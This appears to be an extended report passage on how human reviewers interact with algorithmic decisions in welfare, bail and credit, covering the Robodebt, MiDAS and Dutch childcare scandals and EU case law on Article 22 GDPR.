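Fear of blame can lead some officials to defer to an algorithm and others to override it harshly. A caseworker approves a refusal that she thinks is probably wrong, because she would be blamed for a mistaken payment, while the computer would be blamed for a mistaken refusal. A judge overrides a recommendation to release someone and jails them on fairly slight suspicion, because a mistaken release is much more visible than a mistaken detention.

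Even a little paperwork can strongly discourage a caseworker from overriding a recommendation. Once the effort of overriding matters as much to her as the blame for following wrong advice, she has no reason to override, even if she is certain the advice is wrong. She also has less reason to check a recommendation if she must be very sure it is wrong before an override is worthwhile. If she needs to be 90 percent sure and starts out thinking that 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, she is unlikely to find enough evidence in an ordinary file to change her decision, so she may as well not open it.

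McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a more general version without the effort term. An official and her agency agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, but she suffers an extra penalty if she makes a mistake after departing from the recommendation. A judge who considers an unnecessary detention and a mistaken release equally bad would, on her own, release anyone whose risk of misconduct is 50 percent or less. If the tool recommends detention and the extra penalty is as large as the harm of the mistake, she releases only people whose risk is a third or less.

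An agency keeps a judge in the process because she has information that no one else has, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. If the agency penalises her for using this information, she stops acting on some of it. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the results can then be worse than if she had decided without any algorithm.

McLaughlin and Spiess also expect institutions to punish risky departures from cautious advice more than cautious departures from risky advice. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may be sued. The cautious choice varies by office. It may be refusing a claim at a benefits agency worried about fraud, and it is usually opening an investigation at a child protection service.

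The best field evidence for the model is how Kentucky's judges responded to their new default. Albright attributes their response to shared blame, which lowers $b_f$ in the model. If $b_f$ fell from 9 to 4, the judge in the table would detain against the advice only if $q$ exceeded 20 percent, instead of 10 percent.

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that Kentucky's tool added up points for each defendant and recommended release without money bail only for scores up to 13. Albright estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases before the reform. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off.

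Albright also cites a study of the opposite change, in which the US immigration authority removed release recommendations from its risk tool. Its release rate fell by half. We would expect a fall if the recommendations had protected officers from blame for releasing people, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for all of it.

However, nobody has measured $b_f$ or $b_o$, and the model can fit almost any behaviour if their values are chosen freely. The example of the judge fits the pattern of overrides in Utah but not the one in Dane County, where most overrides were releases. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that their results follow from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. People who treat the recommendation as their starting point would regret a mistake more if they made it by departing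 from the recommendation than by following it, even if no manager found out. An agency that promised not to blame staff might therefore see less change than it hoped.

### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming that person protects the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

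Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. It later emerged that managers had put up with the faulty pipework for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

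A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking for when Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to make sure that its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

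Elish relies mainly on how newspapers and official reports described these few famous accidents. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer's software. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and the public learned of it nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely to form right after a dramatic accident, before anyone understands it.

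Experiments support a narrower version of the idea, that a human's mistake draws attention away from the machine's. In a 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues, people read about fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one of them had made a mistake, readers blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, readers blamed the machine less than the human.

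Following an algorithm's advice can also protect the human from blame. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and two colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after an AI recommended a dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the recommendation than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the recommendation gave the doctor no similar protection. This fits Albright's account of blame-sharing better than Elish's. An official who approves a conventional recommendation is relatively safe, while one who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has nobody to share the blame with.

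Large administrative failures may resemble the Therac-25 more than a car crash, because the harm builds up slowly over thousands of decisions. After the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for instance, the government resigned. A caseworker is probably more likely to become a crumple zone after a single shocking event, such as the death of a child whose family she decided not to investigate. If she expects to be blamed, she will decide defensively, even if she does not know how often this happens to colleagues.

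### Support for independent judgment

Many officials resist these pressures, and some have institutional support. American judges are evaluated on the reasoning in their written opinions, not on what a defendant did later, which should protect a well-argued override. McLaughlin and Spiess doubt that the protection is complete, since an evaluator who knows that the defendant reoffended may find the reasoning weaker. In negligence cases against doctors, courts consider whether the treatment departed from accepted practice. This standard supports a doctor who rejects unorthodox advice from a computer, but it will count against her if following the computer becomes accepted practice.

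Professional independence can also make a useful tool ineffective. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in a research summary that organisations influence judges' resistance to risk scores, which helps to explain why such reforms can fail. The few mid-Atlantic judges who improved on the algorithm had the same freedom to override it as the many who did worse.

Appeals can change the balance of blame. If claimants regularly overturn wrongful refusals, and the agency traces each one to the person who approved it, following bad advice brings that person more blame. Raising $b_f$ from 2 to 8 for the caseworker in the model would lower her threshold from 90 to about 56 percent. Appeals have this effect only when people can challenge the mistake. Polish jobseekers had no formal appeal against their category, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, although AlgorithmWatch reports that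 many complained under general administrative law.

Agencies can also build a tool around the caseworker's judgment. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes a simple one that helped staff take a child's experience of trauma into account and led to better outcomes. The agency had to invest heavily in the surrounding support before staff could use it properly.

In Poland, most resistance to the algorithm occurred outside individual cases. Trade unions, the ombudsman and the data protection authority raised concerns about it, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German research institute HIIG. The state audit office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of employment offices called the categories useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The advisers' low override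 rate therefore reflected the conditions they worked under more than their trust in the algorithm.

The ombudsman took the matter to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified the data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The case was about who had written the rules, so the court did not have to decide whether an adviser who had a few minutes and worked under a nervous manager could correct a wrong category.

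## What did human checks do when automated benefit systems failed?

Public agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used computers to help decide which benefit recipients owed money, and wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. In all three places, officials handled some cases themselves. They made some mistakes because they lacked time or information, and better working conditions might have prevented those. But they also applied rules that were unlawful or extremely harsh, and an official who applied such a rule carefully would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer.

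### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because the law bases each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Employers report pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures and told people to explain any difference. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview from the report of the Royal Commission, Catherine Holmes's public inquiry into the scheme.

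A recipient got a letter telling her to go online and check the income her employer had reported. If she did not reply, could not explain why the total differed from what she had reported, or confirmed it, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, and added a 10 percent penalty.

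Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and correctly claims benefit from January to June. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the tax year. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500 of income while on benefit. A researcher who wrote an expert report for the Commission explained in The Conversation that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

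Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with large differences and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required the employer to supply more exact pay details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt.

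Those savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. Recipients now had to find the evidence, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. By late January 2017, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 people, had debts based on averaging.

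IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Automation surely explains the scale, since the department went from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week. But in a manual version in 2015, staff handled the cases instead of the website and still used the employer's figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Later, when the website worked badly, the department brought in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but continued the averaging.

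### Warnings that reached the department

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. A paper sent to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging.

Officials also had practical objections. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. Once the scheme was running, staff could see that its assumptions did not fit the people they dealt with. A former employee of Centrelink, the agency that deals with benefit recipients, said in evidence that they had raised this at staff meetings and been told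 in strong terms to stop (Riotact, 2023). Another compliance worker told the Commission that managers ranked staff on a spreadsheet by the calls they made and the debts they raised.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal had much more power than these employees. Its members were independent of the department and could set debts aside. A number of them did, reasoning that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases as directed but continued to average everyone else's income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal to settle the question. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

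Institutional oversight did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether it was legal. The Department of Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which defended averaging "as a last resort" without citing any legislation or case law. When he pressed for earlier advice, the department handed over the 2014 warning with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman left the legal question out of his report, and ministers then cited that report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised.

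Two recipients finally forced the government to act by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General advised that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence, and in November the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

### How often was MiDAS wrong?

Michigan introduced its unemployment system, MiDAS, to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The system checked for differences between what workers and their employers had reported. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, told the public radio station Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS then issued a fraud finding very quickly, with nobody involved. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the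 yearly average. A finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

Critics often put MiDAS's error rate at 93 percent. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure from a review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The percentage is correct for the cases reviewed, which were fewer than half of the total.

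The state later published two more sets of results. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives interim figures for cases with some staff involvement, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the final figures.

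| Review | Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, partial | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, partial | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures are 85 and 44 percent. The familiar comparison of 93 with 44 percent uses a partial result for the first figure. The gap between the final figures may partly reflect differences between the two groups of cases, and the final review left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

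A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that most of the people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, though it had an interest in saying so. The distinction matters because an honest claimant who had been overpaid might still owe the money, but not a penalty of four times that amount.

The interim review also reports that in 72 percent of the reversed cases in which staff had taken part, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter and used the result as evidence that he was working in weeks when he claimed benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Michigan had made much the same mistake as Australia, and its employees had gone along with it.

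Averaging accounted for roughly 4,950 of the 6,872 reversals, or 34 of every 100 cases in the interim review. An investigator who followed the averaging rule and made no other mistakes would still have left all of those findings in place. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13 percent instead of 47.5 percent. Some of the remaining mistakes should have been easy to find. In 5 percent of the reversals, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud. In another 15 percent, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, which an investigator might have done the first time.

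Gray and a colleague took their concerns to the US Department of Labor in 2015, Michigan Public reported. Appeals offered limited protection. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals upheld the fraud finding, but that many people had not received proper notice and so could not appeal in time. The state agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. After its reviews, it began refunding more than $20.8 million, and those who had sued later won a $20 million settlement.

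### The Dutch reviewers and the repayment rule

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority works out the final amount once it knows their income and costs. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications.

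Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed files with high risk scores were not told why the model had scored them so highly. They could ask parents for contracts, invoices and bank statements, but the score gave them only a general reason for suspicion and no specific doubt to check. They also could not tell whether nationality had contributed to a family's selection. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority in 2021.

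The worst financial damage came when a reviewer did find something wrong. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, a family with costs of €12,000 and a benefit of €10,000 had to pay €2,000 itself. If it could prove only €1,500 of that, an official who correctly noticed the missing €500 would demand the full €10,000 back. Parents whom the authority judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan.

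The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that Parliament's legislation did allow the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. A caseworker could hardly have adopted this milder reading while the court rejected it.

The model did not select many of the families for review. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud sometimes stopped benefits for all its customers at once. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for cutting off more than 200 families in this way in 2014. Better scores would not have protected these parents, because officials had made the decision about the whole group.

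Ministers and MPs had demanded a tougher approach after news broke in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were fraudulently claiming Dutch benefits. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that it had treated the families in the Ombudsman's case wrongly and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. Journalists, a few persistent MPs and the parents' lawyers eventually exposed what had happened. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry faulted the ministers and the tax authority, as well as parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later.

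### South Africa's checks on bank accounts

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million people with little or no income. They apply online, and the social security agency checks their bank accounts and several government databases every month. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) that both checks were unfair and unreasonable, and that the automated bank check also breached the constitutional provisions on equality and social security.

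Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable. A person could remain listed as receiving student aid or unemployment insurance after the payments had ended, and the agency would refuse the grant without checking. The bank check counted any deposit as income, so a woman who received R700 on behalf of a relative could exceed the monthly limit of R624. If she appealed, she could not submit new evidence, so whoever decided the appeal would have had only the information behind the original refusal. The state conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

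Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the digital application process for a drastic fall in the number of recipients. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but new regulations that month also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the checks cannot account for the whole fall. The applicants relied on a 2021 research report which estimated that about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were wrongly refused. The researchers based that estimate partly on conversations with officials about how old the employment data were.

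The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the state's argument that human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system. This is a serious objection to reviewing everyone, since five minutes a month for each person would occupy nearly 8,000 full-time employees. The objection is weaker if someone looks only at disputed refusals, which would be far fewer. The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

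### Which mistakes could a reviewer have caught?

A reviewer with the file, enough time and permission to contact people could have corrected many of the errors in these systems. No amount of careful review would have corrected the others, because they came from the reviewer's instructions.

| System | A better-placed reviewer could have caught | Only a change of rule or policy could have fixed |
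|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Income counted twice because an employer's name did not match | Treating an average as proof of a debt |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings where there was no overpayment | Averaging wages over a quarter |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Doubts that the parent's documents could settle | Reclaiming a full year's benefit over a small shortfall; scoring by nationality |
| South African grant | Out-of-date database entries | Counting every deposit as income; barring new evidence on appeal |

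Australia's old manual reviews mostly avoided errors from averaging income because officers collected actual pay details. Michigan's investigators could also have avoided averaging by asking employers for weekly wages, although the agency found that employers were often slow to cooperate. But at the old rate of 20,000 files a year, Australia would have taken 43 years to review the mismatches that Robodebt was supposed to cover. The government chose to pursue more cases than officers could properly review, and no individual compliance officer could change that.

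An agency's own quality checks may miss this kind of failure. If Michigan had graded its investigators on whether they followed the averaging rule, those who applied it faithfully would have scored well.

Staff can notice that a rule is producing absurd results, as the Centrelink workers did, but someone with the power to change it has to listen. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting front-line staff about new programs and giving them an open way to report problems. It also recommended that the department identify tribunal rulings that raised significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. These measures would help an agency that did not know its rule was unlawful, but they would have helped less with Robodebt, because officials were warned of this before the scheme began and left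 the warning out of the proposal to Cabinet.

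## When do EU and UK data protection law treat a decision as human?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Someone in the European Union who loses a benefit because of a computer's output can therefore challenge how the agency decided, without first proving that the result was wrong. Article 22 does not apply if a person took a real part in the decision, so agencies have a strong reason to involve someone, and courts have had to work out how much that person must do.

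### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 concerns decisions that have a legal effect on an individual or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect because it settles what the claimant is entitled to. Similarly significant effects include those on access to credit, jobs and university places, according to 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators.

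A decision in someone's favour can also have a legal effect. An agency's automatic decision to pay a claim has one, just as a decision to refuse it would.

It is less clear whether Article 22 covers an algorithm that only selects people for a check. The Dutch government once used a system called SyRI that combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because the legislation behind it breached the right to private life. The court considered that a risk report significantly affected the person named in it, even though the report had no legal effect, but did not decide whether Article 22 applied. The case for treating a fraud flag as a decision is stronger if the flag leads to months of investigation than if it delays a payment by a day, as flags from the UK's Universal Credit model typically do.

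The word "solely" is the hardest part of Article 22 to interpret. Regulators and courts have rejected the literal reading, which would let an agency avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every case, but they have not replaced it with a precise rule.

### When a computer may decide alone

An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis for a benefits office, since a claimant who needs money for food is hardly free to refuse. Benefits are not normally paid under a contract either, so public agencies mostly rely on legislation.

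National legislatures have used this exception in different ways. German agencies may fully automate an administrative decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgment. The Dutch exception for public tasks excludes decisions based on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A Dutch agency can therefore automate a decision based on a fixed income limit more easily than one based on a fraud score. France allows more automation, but its Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control.

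When an automated decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Article 22 also requires "suitable measures" for decisions authorised by legislation. It doesn't list them, but the EU's Court of Justice has treated the same three rights as a minimum. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

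These safeguards are a form of complaint-based review, so they do little for people who never complain.

### The rule for police

Police and prosecutors follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they use personal data to prevent or investigate crime. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The directive has no exception for consent or contracts. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data.

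In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a human check on police data in a case about airline passengers, decided under a different directive. Computers compare booking records with databases and risk criteria, and a person must examine each match before the authorities act on it. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected matches for at least five of every six people the computers identified. This high rejection rate is good evidence that the reviewers were not simply accepting the computers' matches, but it also suggests that the system flagged many innocent travellers.

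The judges did not regard the reviewers alone as a sufficient safeguard. They required governments to give reviewers clear criteria for judging a match, and they ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment process without human intervention. One concern was that nobody might be able to work out why such a system had produced a match. Without that reason, it is hard for a reviewer to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it.

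### More than a token gesture

According to the regulators' 2018 guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

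This test covers the reviewer's position and conduct, but not the quality of the results. Under the guidelines, an employee who reads every file and changes more right answers than wrong ones still counts as meaningfully involved. The test makes sense if its purpose is to ensure that someone considers the individual and takes responsibility, but it is incomplete as a protection against errors.

Authority is also easy to grant only on paper, as happened in Poland's employment offices. The Dutch data protection authority tried to address this problem in 2025 by consulting on practical guidance for meaningful human intervention. It asked organisations to look at the reviewer's knowledge, the design of the software, the decision process and how managers supervise it.

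That approach fits the evidence from workplaces better than a test of formal powers does. But it replaces a yes/no question with many questions of degree, and an agency could do well on most of them and still fail on the decisive one.

### A credit score can be the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

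The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22 and the lender generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never invokes the right.

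The ruling shifts attention from whether a human was present to how much the score influenced the result. This is an improvement, because a bank employee can sign every refusal without affecting any of them. But the ruling also makes a credit agency's legal duties depend on how lenders use its score, which the agency may not be able to observe. One lender might draw strongly on a score that another treats as a minor factor.

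The case concerned a private company and contracts, but the Court's reasoning applies naturally to public agencies that buy scores or produce their own. Otherwise, an agency could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between two departments. An agency that calculates the score and takes the decision is responsible for both in any case.

### A caseworker who accepts 97 percent of scores

Suppose a benefits office scores 1,000 claims, and a caseworker follows the score in 970 of them. That figure suggests that she draws strongly on the scores, but it is not enough on its own to show that she does.

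Someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know how often a high-risk score leads to one. Suppose the software rates 100 of the 1,000 claims as high risk, which counts as a recommendation to refuse, and the other 900 as low risk.

| The caseworker's 30 overrides | High-risk claims refused | Share of high-risk claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| She pays 30 claims rated high risk | 70 | 70% |
| She pays 3 claims rated high risk and refuses 27 rated low risk | 97 | 97% |
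| She refuses 30 claims rated low risk | 100 | 100% |

The second and third patterns, but not the first, resemble the almost automatic refusals in SCHUFA. If the software rated only 30 claims as high risk, the caseworker could pay all 30 and still have followed 97 percent of the scores.

Agreement is also different from reliance. Suppose she refuses 97 of the 100 high-risk claims when she can see the score, and an equally careful colleague who cannot see it refuses 95. The score then has little influence, because she would have made nearly the same refusals without it. If the colleague refuses only 50, the score probably influences her decisions strongly. Few agencies collect figures like these, although the Dane County bail trial did.

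Without a comparison, a court would have to examine how she works. The agency would have a stronger argument if she read the whole file, had information that the software lacked and gave reasons specific to each claimant. Evidence that she spent only two minutes on each case, or that her manager discouraged overrides, would help the claimant. The agency would benefit especially from evidence that she resists faulty scores, as Allegheny County's call workers did.

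If 97 percent of high-risk scores lead to refusals, and she has little other information, SCHUFA suggests that the score counts as the decision. The agency would then need legislation that authorises the automated decision and protects the claimant. If she investigates each claim and usually reaches the same conclusion as the score, the decision is more likely to be hers. The Court set no percentage, so national courts could reasonably disagree about cases in between.

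A legal test based on influence can also conflict with reducing errors. If the software is wrong in 3 percent of cases, a perfect reviewer would accept 97 percent of its recommendations. An agency that encouraged more overrides to prove human involvement could easily make its decisions worse.

### Suspended drivers and sorted jobseekers

Uber told the Amsterdam district court that people, not computers, had decided to deactivate several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Its software detected suspicious behaviour, and a specialist team investigated. Two employees had to agree before Uber removed a driver. The court accepted in 2021 that this was human involvement.

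The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. Two employees had signed off on each decision, but the court found that Uber had not shown that either had a real influence on it. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side in person. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

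In a parallel case, the district court had already decided that Ola, another ride-hailing company, imposed deductions and fines on drivers through solely automated decisions. The appeal court decided that Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles were also solely automated decisions. These rulings cover private companies, but a benefits office bears the same burden of proof, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

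Austria's public employment service, the AMS, is a closer comparison with government decisions. It developed an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work from details such as age, gender, education and employment history. People with at least a 66 percent chance of a short spell of work within seven months went into the top group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of a longer spell within two years went into the bottom group. Everybody else went into the middle group, where the AMS wanted to concentrate its most expensive support. Being a woman lowered the estimate, because women had found work less often in the past. Advisers could change a jobseeker's group.

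The Austrian data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide introduction. A federal court overturned the ban that December, partly because the advisers had the final say and the AMS had instructed them not to adopt the result without question. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court set that judgment aside and sent the case back for the lower court to establish how far the advisers' decisions depended on the algorithm.

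A court therefore has to ask what the advisers would do in practice, not only whether they were told to think independently. That is hard to know for a system the AMS had only tested. Austrian advisers might have had better training or more freedom than their Polish counterparts, who changed almost none of the categories. A trial comparing advisers' decisions with and without the categories would have provided much better evidence than the instructions.

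### What the person can find out

If a decision counts as automated, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested she could not afford it.

The Court held that the credit agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. One suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell a claimant that the software would have rated her low risk if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of two months. She could then point out that the address was out of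 date, or that she had moved to escape a violent partner.

If the agency says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which will weigh the claimant's interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy. National legislation cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. The ruling makes it harder for a vendor to keep the workings of a public system entirely secret, though the claimant may still not see everything the court sees.

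Claimants whose cases a person really decided can ask for the personal data that the agency holds, including a score, but the GDPR clearly guarantees an explanation of the logic only for automated decisions. Adding a conscientious reviewer can therefore reduce what a claimant is entitled to learn about the software. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately covers oversight of high-risk systems, even when a person takes the decision.

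### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. Its wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft for negotiation among the member states' governments. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that allows such decisions only under one of the same three exceptions. The Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so this would change less than it appears to, although the wording of a right may still influence how courts resolve doubtful cases.

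The Commission's change to the contract exception is more substantial. At present, if an organisation claims that an automated decision is necessary for a contract, regulators expect it to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, the exception would apply even if a person could take the decision. A bank with enough staff to read every loan application could therefore leave the decisions to a computer. The change would not affect most benefit decisions, because they do not depend on a contract.

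The proposal also appears to contain a drafting error. It replaces the first two paragraphs of Article 22 with a single paragraph that includes the exceptions, but leaves the third paragraph, on safeguards, unchanged. That paragraph gives people the right to human intervention in cases covered by "paragraph 2", which would no longer exist. A court would probably still apply the safeguards, since nothing in the proposal suggests that the Commission meant to remove them.

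The governments first responded by dropping the change. EDRi, a digital rights network, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the amendment to Article 22 appeared to have been removed from the February text, and welcomed this. The document of 20 February prints the Commission's wording with deletions struck through, so in a copy that loses the formatting, the deleted paragraph can look as if it is still proposed.

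An amendment to Article 22 returned in April. The Cypriot government, which was then chairing the talks, said in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that several governments had asked for a compromise. The new version kept the prohibition, the limited exceptions and the form of a right. But its recital, a passage that helps courts interpret the law, adopted the Commission's position on contracts. In a May draft, the Council of the EU (2026) stated this position explicitly, saying that a human's ability to make a decision does not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the recital also restated people's right not to be subject to automated processing,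 except under certain conditions.

The compromise would therefore protect the principle of Article 22 while making one of its exceptions easier to use. In June, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) listed no changes to the article or the recital since the previous draft.

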